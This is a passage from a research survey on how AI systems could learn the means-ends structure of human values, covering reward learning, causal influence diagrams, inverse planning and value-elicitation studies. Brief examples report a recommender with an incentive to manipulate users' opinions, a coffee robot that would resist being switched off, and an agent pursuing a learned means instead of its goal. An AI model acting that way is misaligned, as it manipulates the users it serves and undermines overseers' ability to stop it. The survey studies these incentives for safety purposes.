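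Knox and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the learned numbers, so loops can get positive totals by accident. In 30 worlds, the researchers let some clips run past the end of the task, where every further step has a reward of 0, which gave the learner a fixed point for comparison. The highest learned number in each state moved closer to 0, where it should be for an optimal advantage, and the agent that added up rewards did much better. The agent that chose the action with the highest number in each state did not need the remedy, because adding a constant to all the numbers doesn't change which is highest.

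Across 100 worlds, agents also learned faster with the learned advantage as their reward than with the true reward. The conditions were favourable, with 100,000 comparisons that contained no random errors. As in Enduro, a signal at every step was easier to learn from than a reward at the end.

### Two people with one goal and different beliefs

The experiments so far mostly show what goes wrong when a learner combines reward and expectations into one number. Marklund and Van Roy tested a learner that keeps them separate, in a five-by-five grid where a robot should reach the top right corner and stay there. That corner has a reward of 1, and every other cell has a reward of 0.

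Two simulated people share this goal but disagree about how the grid works. The first believes the robot can't pass through the outer walls. The second believes a robot that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side, which would make every corner close to the goal. A clip that ends in the bottom left corner therefore looks bad to the first person and good to the second.

The learner was trained on pairs of randomly generated clips of length 3, with choices generated from the bootstrapped return by the usual exponential formula. It fitted 50 numbers, a reward and a state value for each of the 25 cells. To make the problem harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. After rescaling the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1, they measured the root-mean-square error across the cells. With about 15,000 comparisons, the error fell to 0.1. A reward function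 that put the whole reward in the wrong corner would have an error of about 0.28.

The learner recovered the same reward function from both people. It encoded their beliefs about the walls, whether true or false, in the separate state values, as the Alignment Theorem predicts. A learner with only one number per cell would have had to encode those beliefs in the reward.

The grid learner needed 15,000 comparisons for a grid of 25 cells, which would take a person 20 hours at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a robot can do a good backflip with an inaccurate reward function, and the grid learner could not apply what it learned about one cell to another. But they suggest why a designer might prefer the simpler method until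 its mistakes became serious.

Marklund and Van Roy also multiplied the first person's state values by 2, 4 and 8, and each increase slowed learning further. Under the exponential formula, when two clips end in states of equal value, a lead of 1 in reward raises the probability of choosing the better clip from 0.5 to 0.73. If one clip's end state is already worth 8 more, the same extra reward raises the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. The person then makes nearly the same choices with or without the extra reward, so the learner finds out almost nothing about the reward.

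Comparing clips that end in the same cell solves this problem because the state values cancel. In the experiment, these comparisons sped up learning, most of all when state values were large. A designer could create such pairs in a simulator that can replay different routes to the same place. This would be harder with conversations, because two different exchanges seldom leave someone in exactly the same position.

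This experiment tests whether the method works with a finite number of comparisons. It doesn't test whether people choose the way the method assumes, because Marklund and Van Roy generated the choices with the same formula the learner used to interpret them. In a similar experiment with real people, researchers would need to control what participants believe about the grid, for example by telling half of them that the edges wrap round.

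### Evidence since 2025

The newer work has advanced the theory more than the experiments. Marklund and colleagues proved in 2026 that slightly conflating means with ends can be disastrous, but for an example of a trained agent that stops at a means, they still rely on the ladder example from 2018. They leave to future work how the failure appears in real environments and how to reduce it.

The studies described here make arguments about language models but do not test those arguments directly. Knox and colleagues reinterpreted existing training methods without training a language model, and Marklund and colleagues' AI therapist is hypothetical. A direct test could adapt the unlocked-door method. Raters might prefer answers that ask a clarifying question, because the question leads to a better answer later. Researchers could then give the reward model requests that are already clear, to check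 whether it has learned to reward the question even when there is nothing left to find out.

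## Formal models that store the links

Marklund and Van Roy's grid learner stored a reward and a state value for each cell, but not what leads to what. Several groups have proposed models that also store these links.

### Values that people never get to show

De Font-Reaulx wants such a map because a system that learns from behaviour has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample, which he calls the value generalization problem. This problem is separate from the ambiguity of rewards, because even a system that correctly interpreted every choice it observed would not know what the person thinks about things that have never come up, such as a scorpion in the bedroom.

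Statistics can fill some of the gaps. Spotify, for example, uses a person's listening history and the habits of other listeners to predict whether that person will like an unfamiliar band. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works everywhere, because many values depend on circumstances that few other people share, and a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe has no earlier cases to learn from. The gaps also matter more as systems become more capable, because a program that could cause a catastrophe would need to predict how people feel about catastrophes, while one that only picks the next song needs to predict just their musical tastes.

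De Font-Reaulx's solution is to predict values from other values. Much of what people want follows from a shorter list of wishes and some facts about the world, as the dislike of scorpions does. The method only works for values that are means. His examples of what people value include Liverpool scoring and the preservation of the tiger. If someone values either as an end, they have no further reason for it that a system could use to predict it. How much the method helps therefore depends on what share of people's values are means, which he doesn't estimate.

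### Miriam's network

De Font-Reaulx draws Miriam's reasons for getting vaccinated as a small network. One arrow runs from getting the flu shot to being vaccinated, and another from being vaccinated to not having the flu. Each arrow represents a causal link that Miriam believes exists. Her explanations run in the opposite direction, since she gets the shot to be vaccinated and wants to be vaccinated to avoid the flu.

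A system with this network can reason in both directions. If it knows that Miriam doesn't want the flu and that she believes the vaccine helps, it can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get a shot. If it sees her getting a shot, it can infer that she values being vaccinated, and then that she wants to avoid the flu. That last inference is less certain, since her employer might require the vaccine or she might want to protect a grandparent. But if it is right, the system can also predict her preferences in situations that don't involve vaccines, such as that she would rather not share an office with a colleague who has the flu.

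De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for what an outcome o is worth to a person in total:

V(o) = r(o) + sum over i of Impact(o, x_i)

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and the x_i are the outcomes that o affects. The simple version of Impact is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

This is the expected value if o happens minus the expected value if it doesn't, counting only what depends on x.

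Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She puts her risk of flu at 0.02 if she is vaccinated and 0.10 if she isn't. The expected values are −2 and −10, so the impact of vaccination is 8. If she doesn't care about the vaccine for its own sake, r is 0 and V is also 8. If she dislikes needles and r is −1, V is 7. The formula keeps her dislike of needles separate from the protection she expects, while her CP-net could represent only the dislike.

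If Miriam were already immune, vaccination would make no difference to her risk, and its impact would be 0:

| | State value if vaccinated | State value if unvaccinated | Impact of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| Already immune | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Impact subtracts what would have happened anyway, but state value includes it, so the state value of being vaccinated is about the same in both rows and slightly higher for the Miriam who doesn't need the vaccine. Optimal advantage instead subtracts the value of the best available action, so for the Miriam at risk it would score getting the vaccine 0 and skipping it −8.

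Like Jeffrey's theory, the simple version of the formula could attribute the benefits of handwashing to a useless vaccine. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces "given that o happens" with "if someone intervened to make o happen", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(o). Vaccinating Miriam would not make her more likely to wash her hands, so the impact of a useless vaccine would be 0.

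### The formula on longer chains

De Font-Reaulx works out only the case where the means leads directly to the end. The following check of a longer chain is not from his paper. Suppose that phoning a neighbour raises someone's chance of getting a spare key from 0.25 to 0.75, and that they get into a room worth 10 if and only if they have the key. The call then adds (0.75 − 0.25) × 10 = 5 in expected value.

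The formula gives having the key a V of 10, because the room is certain with it and impossible without it. It also needs a V for not having the key. The paper doesn't define this separately, but the same formula gives −10. The gap between the two is then 20, so a call that closes half of it scores 10, twice the value it adds.

The error comes from counting the room twice, once as a gain from having the key and once as a loss from lacking it. Each further link doubles the score again. If the key opened a cupboard that held the key to the room, the call would score 20. A system that used the formula this way would prefer plans with more steps, much as an analyst who scored every stage of Keeney's pipeline would favour the route with the most stages.

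The fix is to use ordinary expected values inside the chain and subtract once at the end. Having the key is worth 10 and lacking it is worth 0. The person's expected value is 7.5 with the call and 2.5 without it, so the call is worth 5. Subtracting once also handles overlapping effects, like those of the two alarm clocks.

After this repair, the system has to store only r and the causal world model, from which it can calculate V when needed. It can also find out which ends a means serves. If it sets the penalty for flu to 0 and the value of vaccination drops from 8 to 0, avoiding flu was Miriam's only reason to value vaccination.

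De Font-Reaulx reports no experiments. He cites neuroscience research as evidence that people's brains calculate expected values, but that research doesn't test his formula or show that a program could learn a network like Miriam's from data. He also says he knows of no Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning that includes hierarchies of values.

### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems use a more developed form of such networks, called causal influence diagrams. These have decision nodes for what an agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximize, and other nodes for the rest of the situation. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing affects another.

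*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a program that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing users' opinions. The designers want the program to show users what interests them without manipulating their opinions.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to capture when influencing something is a means to an agent's goal. Roughly, an agent has this incentive on a variable X if changing how its decision affects X, with the decision's other effects held fixed, would change the agent's utility. In an invented example, a program chooses posts to maximize clicks, and a user clicks with probability 0.3 if their opinions are mild and 0.5 if they are heated, whichever posts they see. Angry posts make opinions heated and calm posts keep them mild, so the best policy is to show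 angry posts. If the program still showed angry posts but the user's opinions developed as they would have after calm ones, the probability of a click would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. One can therefore often rule out the incentive from the diagram alone, whatever the probabilities are. If there is a path, the incentive exists under some probabilities, but not necessarily the actual ones.

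The path test excludes things that an agent would benefit from controlling but can't. Setting the user's original opinions would help the program get clicks, but no arrow leads to them from its decision. The test also excludes side effects. In a diagram of Miriam's choice, vaccination and flu are on the path from the shot to her utility, but a sore arm that she doesn't mind is not, even though the shot causes it.

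Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the program's utility, but showing posts the user likes still does. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. One way to exclude that effect is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

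The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, so a system can't use them to work out whether Miriam would queue for an hour to get the vaccine. Someone also has to know the causal relationships before drawing a diagram. Designers often know how they have connected an AI system to its objective, but a system learning a stranger's values starts without knowing the relationships it would need to draw.

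### Intentions and instrumental goals

An instrumental control incentive concerns what would benefit an agent that acts optimally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses the same kind of diagram to define the outcomes for which a particular agent chose its action. In the simplest form of the definition, the agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also guaranteed the outcome.

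For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

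The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so Ward and colleagues count all of them as intended, along with the coffee.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to friends and get a tax deduction, but who would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each benefit is worth 4 and the money is worth 5, so donating is worth 12. Keeping the money would be worth 9 if one benefit came without donating and 13 if two did, so the donor would keep it only in the second case. Under the full definition, an outcome is intended if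 it belongs to one of the smallest sets of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if they came without the action. Any two benefits form such a set, so the donor intends all three. The donor will also receive the charity's newsletter, but it is in none of these sets, so it is not intended.

Ward and colleagues prove that their definition has the same path test as the instrumental control incentive. They also give a version that relies only on observed behaviour, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. This generalizes the test of leaving a door unlocked to see whether a person still fetches the key.

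Ward and colleagues apply this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end, so running right is a reliable means of getting it. An agent trained on the standard game kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did not run to the end when a coin was in front of it, and they conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

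CoinRun also shows that an agent can learn to pursue a means even when the designers' objective is right, whereas in the ladder example the learned reward function itself seemed to reward the means.

The behavioural test alone doesn't distinguish means from ends, because the coffee robot changes its behaviour whether someone guarantees the beans or the coffee. Comparing the two changes would show that the beans are the means, because the robot would still make coffee if the beans were guaranteed but would stop getting beans if the coffee were guaranteed.

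### Inferring goals and subgoals from actions

Influence diagrams can represent means and ends once someone has drawn them. Inverse planning is a way to infer them from what a person does. It starts with a model of how someone with a given goal would plan, and uses Bayes' rule to work back from the person's actions to their goal:

P(goal | actions) is proportional to P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman walking down the street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one walker in five has a letter to post. A walker with a letter detours past the postbox with probability 0.9, and one without a letter does so with probability 0.05. An observer who sees the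 detour should put the probability of a letter at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged the figures' goals, either during the movement or afterwards. In a third experiment, they predicted what a figure would do next. In the models, each step carried a small penalty, and the figures usually, but not always, took an efficient route. In some versions, a figure could also change its goal or pursue a subgoal on the way. Baker and colleagues concluded that people's judgements were consistent with approximately rational inference, and that people could adopt different ideas of what a goal is.

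*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) extended the method to whole lists of subgoals. Its 29 participants watched workers walk through a simulated warehouse, collecting items on the way to a delivery point. Each job had one or more lists of required items. Workers could also pick up extra items if this didn't lengthen their route, so collecting an item didn't prove the worker needed it. Participants saw eight routes for each of 22 jobs and had to work out how many lists the job had and what was on them.

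A detour was strong evidence that an item was on a list. When workers took no detours, participants could still notice that the same items turned up too often for coincidence. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for a version that interpreted each route separately and 0.495 for a simpler rule that treated every collected item as required.

These correlations show that the model infers what people infer, which could still be wrong. A second experiment used a simulation in which the correct lists were known. A simulated helper watched a worker set off, guessed which item the worker needed and fetched it. After seeing a few earlier routes, a helper that used the inferred lists did almost as well as one given the correct lists.

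Robotics researchers have used subgoals to make inverse reinforcement learning more efficient. *HIRL* (2016) describes tasks that succeed only if a robot reaches a series of subgoals in order. It replaces the single reward for success with a local reward for each stage. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pan, Xu and colleagues asked a human expert to supply the subgoals. Their program then needed only a fraction as many demonstrations as the standard method.

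A subgoal can come before a goal without being a means to it. In the warehouse, collecting the listed items is a means to completing the job, because the delivery earns nothing without them. But a woman who posts a letter on her way to work doesn't post it in order to get to work. Both appear in an observed route as a stop before a destination. To tell them apart, a system has to determine whether the destination would still be worth reaching if the person missed the stop.

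### Skills that look like preferences

People don't consider every possible means each time they act, and a system that assumes they do can mistake a familiar means for an end. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) give the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might have been quicker, but the person considered only walking and a taxi, which had served them well before. A system that assumed they had considered every option might conclude that they like sitting in taxis.

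Cundy and Filan's method assumes instead that people choose among single actions and ready-made skills, such as driving to a familiar place. They tested it on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid who sometimes drove to a familiar spot near the destination and continued from there. Up to five cells could be entered without a penalty, while every other move carried one. The program had to use five observed trips to work out which cells had no penalty, choosing among about 6.7 million reward functions.

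The new method gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55 without any information about the driver's skills, while the standard method gave it less than 0.03. In a related test where the new method was given the driver's skills, the probability that the standard method assigned to the true reward function fell as it processed more trips.

The advantage was smaller on human data. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan modelled players as knowing how to reach about 150 common articles, such as "United States" and "Europe". This raised the accuracy of predicting a player's target from 62 to 66 per cent. The method was still less accurate than an earlier one that used hand-made features of the articles. The amount of computation it needs also generally grows exponentially with the number of states.

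Cundy and Filan's driver still plans, but people also act from habit. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out that a habit depends on what brought reward in the past rather than on a current plan. A program that assumed people were planning would look for a goal behind someone's absent-minded drive to their old office. Later inverse planning models can infer habits as well as preferences, beliefs and costs, according to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*.

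### An agent with values above its plans

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a hierarchy with values at the top. Their system, ValuePlanner, controls a character in a simulated home without being told what to do. It starts with weights on seven values, including achievement, physical security, and stewardship (looking after the home). The team adapted the seven from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

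A language model proposes subgoals that would serve the weighted values, and a second component criticizes them. A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that achieves each subgoal. The subgoals describe desired results, such as a full cup, and leave out intermediate steps, such as turning on the tap, so the planning program determines the means. If it can't find a plan, the language model has to revise the subgoal.

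Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner with five sets of weights and two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. It scored 17.08 on total value gained, compared with 11.91 for the best of four other systems, though scores varied widely between runs. Without any rounds of criticism, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, so its lead seems to come mostly from revising its plans rather than from the hierarchy.

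ValuePlanner's actions revealed its assigned values no more clearly than the other systems' actions did. A language model inferred the ranking of the values from the character's actions, and its agreement with the true ranking was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.75 to 0.81 for the others. A language model also scored the value gained, though its scores correlated strongly with human judgements in a study with 13 people.

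ValuePlanner connects values to plans, but it adds up the gains on the seven values and doesn't store links between them. Tidying a room, for example, often counts towards both stewardship and the security of the home. Counting both is correct if these are separate ends, but if a person wants a tidy room only because it is safer, the total counts the same benefit twice. The experiment can't show whether they are separate ends, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the weights rather than learning them from a person.

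### Learning beliefs as well as values

To learn a person's means-ends network, a system also has to learn their beliefs, which behaviour often doesn't reveal. Suppose a system learns that Miriam would accept up to 8 points of inconvenience to get vaccinated. This fits the earlier numbers, a flu worth −100 and a vaccine that reduces her risk by 0.08. It would fit equally well if flu were worth only −20 to her but she thought the vaccine reduced her risk by 0.4. A mask that reduces the risk by 0.05 would be worth 5 points to her in the first case and 1 in the second, so the system could overvalue or undervalue it.

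Asking her how much she thinks the vaccine helps would settle the matter. In 2009, Baker and colleagues avoided the difficulty by assuming that the figures in the mazes had true beliefs about the mazes. That assumption is reasonable when the figure can see the maze, but it would lead a program to conclude that Ben, who took the wrong can, wanted anchovies. Later models infer beliefs and desires together. They have predicted people's judgements well, but *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* notes that they have done so in constrained settings with a limited set of possible beliefs and desires.

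The number of beliefs to learn also grows quickly with the number of causes. If Miriam thinks her risk of flu depends on vaccination, handwashing and whether a colleague is ill, a system may have to learn a separate probability for each of eight combinations. It could instead assume that the three effects combine in some simple way, but it would then get her reasons wrong if she thought, for example, that handwashing was pointless after a vaccine.

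A model that uses the true causal relationships instead of the person's beliefs about them can get the person's reasons wrong even when it gets their ends right. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a diagram of the actual situation, hitting the pedestrian leads to the death that Louis wanted. But Louis didn't hit the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was, and only a diagram of his beliefs would show this.

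### Acting on a false belief

A system that has learned someone's beliefs may find that some are false, as with de Font-Reaulx's smoker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person values the pleasure of smoking at 5 and a serious illness at −100. They think smoking raises their risk of illness by 0.01, so they value smoking at 4. If it actually raises the risk by 0.3, smoking is worth −25 by their own ends.

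A system that stored only the 4 would buy the cigarettes. A system that stored the person's ends and beliefs separately could calculate both numbers, but it would then have to choose between what the person asks for and what would serve their ends. De Font-Reaulx does not settle which it should choose.

The system could often avoid the choice by telling the person the facts, as it could tell Ben what is in the can. It could also look for a less risky way to provide the same pleasure, like the healthier ice cream for Alice. It has to choose if the smoker has seen the evidence, thinks it is exaggerated and still wants cigarettes. Buying them would damage the smoker's health, which the smoker cares about. Refusing would mean acting on the system's beliefs instead of the smoker's, and if the system's belief were the false one, it would be denying the smoker something worth 4 for no reason.

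## Studies that draw networks and hierarchies of values from people

Behaviour often doesn't reveal why someone wants something, but researchers can ask. Decision analysts, marketing researchers and psychologists have asked people for decades how their values are connected. Their diagrams show words joined by lines, but the lines stand for different relations, and only some are means-ends links.

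### Asking why something matters

According to the summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an analyst starts by collecting a list of objectives. If several people are involved, each makes a list alone, so the first speaker's ideas don't steer the others. The analyst then asks why each objective is important, to separate means from fundamental objectives.

Someone may also answer that reducing child deaths in car accidents is important because reducing all deaths in car accidents is important. This relation is different, because child deaths are part of the total rather than a cause of it. Keeney therefore draws two diagrams. A hierarchy of fundamental objectives shows which concerns are parts of larger ones, and a means-ends network shows which objectives help achieve others.

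New facts can disprove only one of the two kinds of link, the means-ends link. If a seat belt campaign doesn't get anyone to wear a seat belt, for example, the campaign loses its value. But no discovery about road safety could disprove the link between child deaths and all deaths, because every child's death is a death.

*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), a blog post, lists four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly that help analysts build networks and hierarchies of objectives. In a network, analysts move from a means to its end by asking why an objective is important, and from an end to its means by asking how to achieve it. In a hierarchy, they move up by asking which more general objective it is an aspect of, and down by asking what the person means by it.

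Asking why an objective matters finds only the ends that objective serves. *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of air pollution standards, whose developers have usually concentrated on parts per million of each pollutant. Asking the people affected about their values would also bring up health, visibility and jobs. Cleaner air improves health and visibility, so an analyst could find both by asking why pollutant levels matter. But a strict standard might harm jobs, so the analyst would need another starting point to find that concern.

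Keeney also deliberately leaves many causes out of his network. It should include only means that the decision-maker can realistically control, because it is meant to help that person find options. An AI assistant may be able to do things that the person can't, so it would need a wider network than an analyst would normally draw.

### A ladder from a shoe to a value

Jonathan Gutman's *A Means-End Chain Model Based on Consumer Categorization Processes* (1982) proposes that people choose a product's features for their consequences, and want those consequences because of more general values. Marketing researchers trace these links in laddering interviews. The researcher starts with a feature that the buyer prefers and keeps asking why it matters until the buyer has no further answer.

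An imaginary buyer, for example, prefers running shoes with thick soles because, she says, they soften each step. Softer steps matter to her because her knees hurt less, and less pain matters because she can keep running with her club. She cares about the club because her friends are there, and she can't give a further reason for wanting friends. Her ladder runs from a feature (thick soles) through three consequences (softer steps, less pain and running with the club) to a value (friendship).

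An assistant given only the lowest rung of her ladder could find her more shoes with thick soles. Given the whole ladder, it could also suggest running on grass, or helping at the club's races if her knees became too bad for running. Helping at races would be no use to someone whose ladder ended in fitness.

Researchers usually interview many people, count how often those people connect each pair of ideas, and draw a map of the connections that reach a minimum count. The map can contain ladders that nobody gave. Suppose half the shoe buyers want thick soles to reduce knee pain so that they can sleep, and the other half want a lower heel to reduce knee pain so that they can run with friends. The map will include a path from thick soles through less knee pain to running with friends. The counts also measure how many people mentioned a connection, not how strongly one thing affects the other.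 The map can help a company plan an advertisement, but an assistant should treat it as a first guess about any particular buyer.

### Objectives that people forget to name

An interviewer can ask about an objective only after someone has mentioned it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how many of their own objectives people could name. Business students listed everything that mattered to them in a decision. They then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

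The first two groups considered their past choice of a business school. The third group was still choosing a summer internship and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through.

| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Named without help | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (weekend executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
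| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are averages per person. Each group missed more than half of its objectives, including some important ones. In the first group, 10 per cent had not named the objective they later ranked highest, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. These figures were 35 and 79 per cent in the second group, which ranked its objectives about a week later, when people were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves. The internship students rated the importance of their objectives from 1 to 9 and gave an average of 7.4 to those they had named and 6.8 to those they had missed.

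A master list can also suggest objectives that a person didn't have before. Most students would say they want useful contacts once they see that objective listed. As a check, Bond and colleagues added an objective about mentoring other employees to the final rating task. The internship students gave it only 2.9, which shows that they were paying attention to what they rated. But the mentoring objective had not appeared on the master list, so the check can't measure how many of the earlier ticks came from suggestion.

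The studies also combined means with ends. Bond and colleagues point out that one person may want more knowledge only to earn a higher salary, while another enjoys having it, so they could not classify an objective without asking each participant. A student who wrote "get a full-time job offer" but forgot "enhances my résumé" may have left out only a means to an objective already listed. A system that knew how people get jobs could add the missing means, but it could not infer from the same list that the student also wanted to enjoy the summer. The studies don't show how many of the missing objectives were means and how many were ends, which makes the numbers harder to interpret.

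In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked 94 students to list what mattered to them in buying a poster, then showed them a longer list and asked why they had missed so much. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly, by concentrating on a few aspects, and 36 per cent described not thinking hard enough. In the paper's experiments, people named more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they were given the names of categories to fill in or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better.

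### Networks as a way to shorten a list

Public decisions often involve too many objectives, and the list can be too long to weigh sensibly. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that specialists tend to describe their own field in great detail, and that some participants add objectives to favour the option they already prefer.

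The researchers tried several ways of shortening lists of objectives on two completed projects. One was a plan for wastewater near Zürich, where three treatment plants were close to capacity. With ten stakeholders, the project had compared 13 options on 19 objectives. When the researchers drew a means-ends network, they found that three objectives might be means: good management, sufficient drainage capacity and few structural failures in the drains. Each affected other objectives by several routes.

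Removing all three could have been a mistake. A broken sewer can spill wastewater into streets, and the list already had entries for infections caused by wastewater. But a spill can also damage property and disrupt traffic, and no other entry covered those harms. Marttunen and colleagues therefore say an analyst should use the network to ask whether the list counts some benefit twice, whether the suspected means has effects that the list would otherwise miss, and whether that means stands in for something hard to measure.

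The researchers used a different method to choose which objectives to remove, based on how relevant each one was and how much its weight affected the ranking. They removed six, including management quality but neither of the drainage objectives. The best option changed for only one of the ten stakeholders, whose first and second choices swapped places. This suggests that a shorter list would have been enough for the project, but it doesn't test the network, which had identified only one of the six. The researchers also didn't ask the original stakeholders whether they would have accepted the cuts.

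Across the project's options, drainage capacity, structural failures and infections from direct contact with wastewater were strongly correlated, at 0.9 or more for every pair. This could mean that one objective is a means to another, that the objectives overlap, or that something else affects them all. Marttunen and colleagues attribute some of the project's strong correlations to how its planners had combined individual measures into options, which produced groups of options that did well or badly on several objectives at once. A program that treated every strong correlation as a means-ends link would therefore mistake some effects of the planners' groupings for people's reasons for valuing an objective.

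### From influences to means and ends

People often describe what affects what without saying what they want. Tosunlu, Guillaume and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *Conflict Transformation and management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees*, give a procedure for turning such descriptions into means-ends links. It starts with a map in which an arrow from x to y means that x influences y, positively or negatively. The analyst then restates each item as a value where possible and identifies one fundamental value, which influences nothing else on the map.

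The procedure works backwards from that value using two rules:

- If x has a positive influence on y, then y is an end for x.
- If x has a negative influence on y, then y is an end for the absence of x.

One interviewee, an academic who specializes in Kurdish issues and represented the Kurdish side of the conflict with Turkey, thought that assimilation policies made the conflict harder to resolve. Under the second rule, ending those policies becomes a means to resolving it. The procedure repeats this step for whatever influences the new means, until it has processed every arrow. It also removes items with no route to the fundamental value, as it would Miriam's sore arm.

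Tosunlu and colleagues require the resulting ends-means map to be acyclic, meaning that no chain of means and ends leads back to where it started. They prove that a given map of influences leads to exactly one result until the procedure reaches circular chains. After that, the result can depend on which link the procedure removes.

#### Values that support each other

Circles are common. Someone may sleep better after exercise and exercise more after a good night's sleep, and want both for the sake of health. The procedure has to remove one link from every circle. It removes the last link on the longest path if there is only one such path. If several paths tie for the longest, the person chooses which link to give up, and otherwise the choice is arbitrary.

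The choice can change what a means appears to be worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of sleep or exercise directly adds 1 to health, and that each extra unit of either leads to half a unit more of the other. An extra unit of sleep is then worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2 in total.

| Links kept in the map | Apparent value of one extra unit of sleep |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 |
| Sleep helps exercise | 1.5 |
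| Exercise helps sleep | 1 |

An assistant using the last version would see only half the benefit of a better mattress.

Giving each event a time removes the circle and keeps every link. Tonight's sleep helps tomorrow's exercise, which helps tomorrow night's sleep, so no event is a means to itself. A state value in reinforcement learning handles repeated effects this way. A circle can't consist only of means, because if neither sleep nor exercise affected health, and the person wanted neither for itself, every term in the sum would be zero.

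#### What a tree leaves out

Tosunlu and colleagues then turn the map into a tree, where each means may have only one end. If a means serves two ends, they keep the link on the shortest route to the fundamental value. When the routes are equally short, they ask whether the person's preferences about the means differ between the two ends. For example, someone may prefer junk food for pleasure and organic food for health, so "food" becomes two entries. If the preferences depend on each other, as with food and drink at a dinner, they merge the two ends.

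The second interviewee, a senior politician from Turkey's main opposition party, shows how much information a tree can lose. His fundamental value was the power of Turkey. His map linked each of nine means, including social justice, employment, freedom of speech and mother-tongue education, to reducing the power of the PKK, the Kurdish armed group, and also to another end. The procedure deleted all nine links to reducing the PKK's power because the route through that goal was never the shortest. The tree therefore omits his expectation that free speech would weaken the PKK. If a reform turned out to strengthen the PKK, an assistant that had only the tree would have no basis for predicting that he might change his mind about it.

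The exercise found similar means in the two men's trees, a similarity that their statements about each other had hidden. The Kurdish tree led up to democracy and welfare and the Turkish one to national power, but one included reducing repressive policies and the other improving democratic institutions. Tosunlu and colleagues suggest these as a place to begin talks. A list of ends alone would not show that people with different ends can agree on a means. Tosunlu and colleagues present the study as a test of the method and acknowledge that two interviews can't represent either side of such a large conflict.

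### Links that mean "wiser than"

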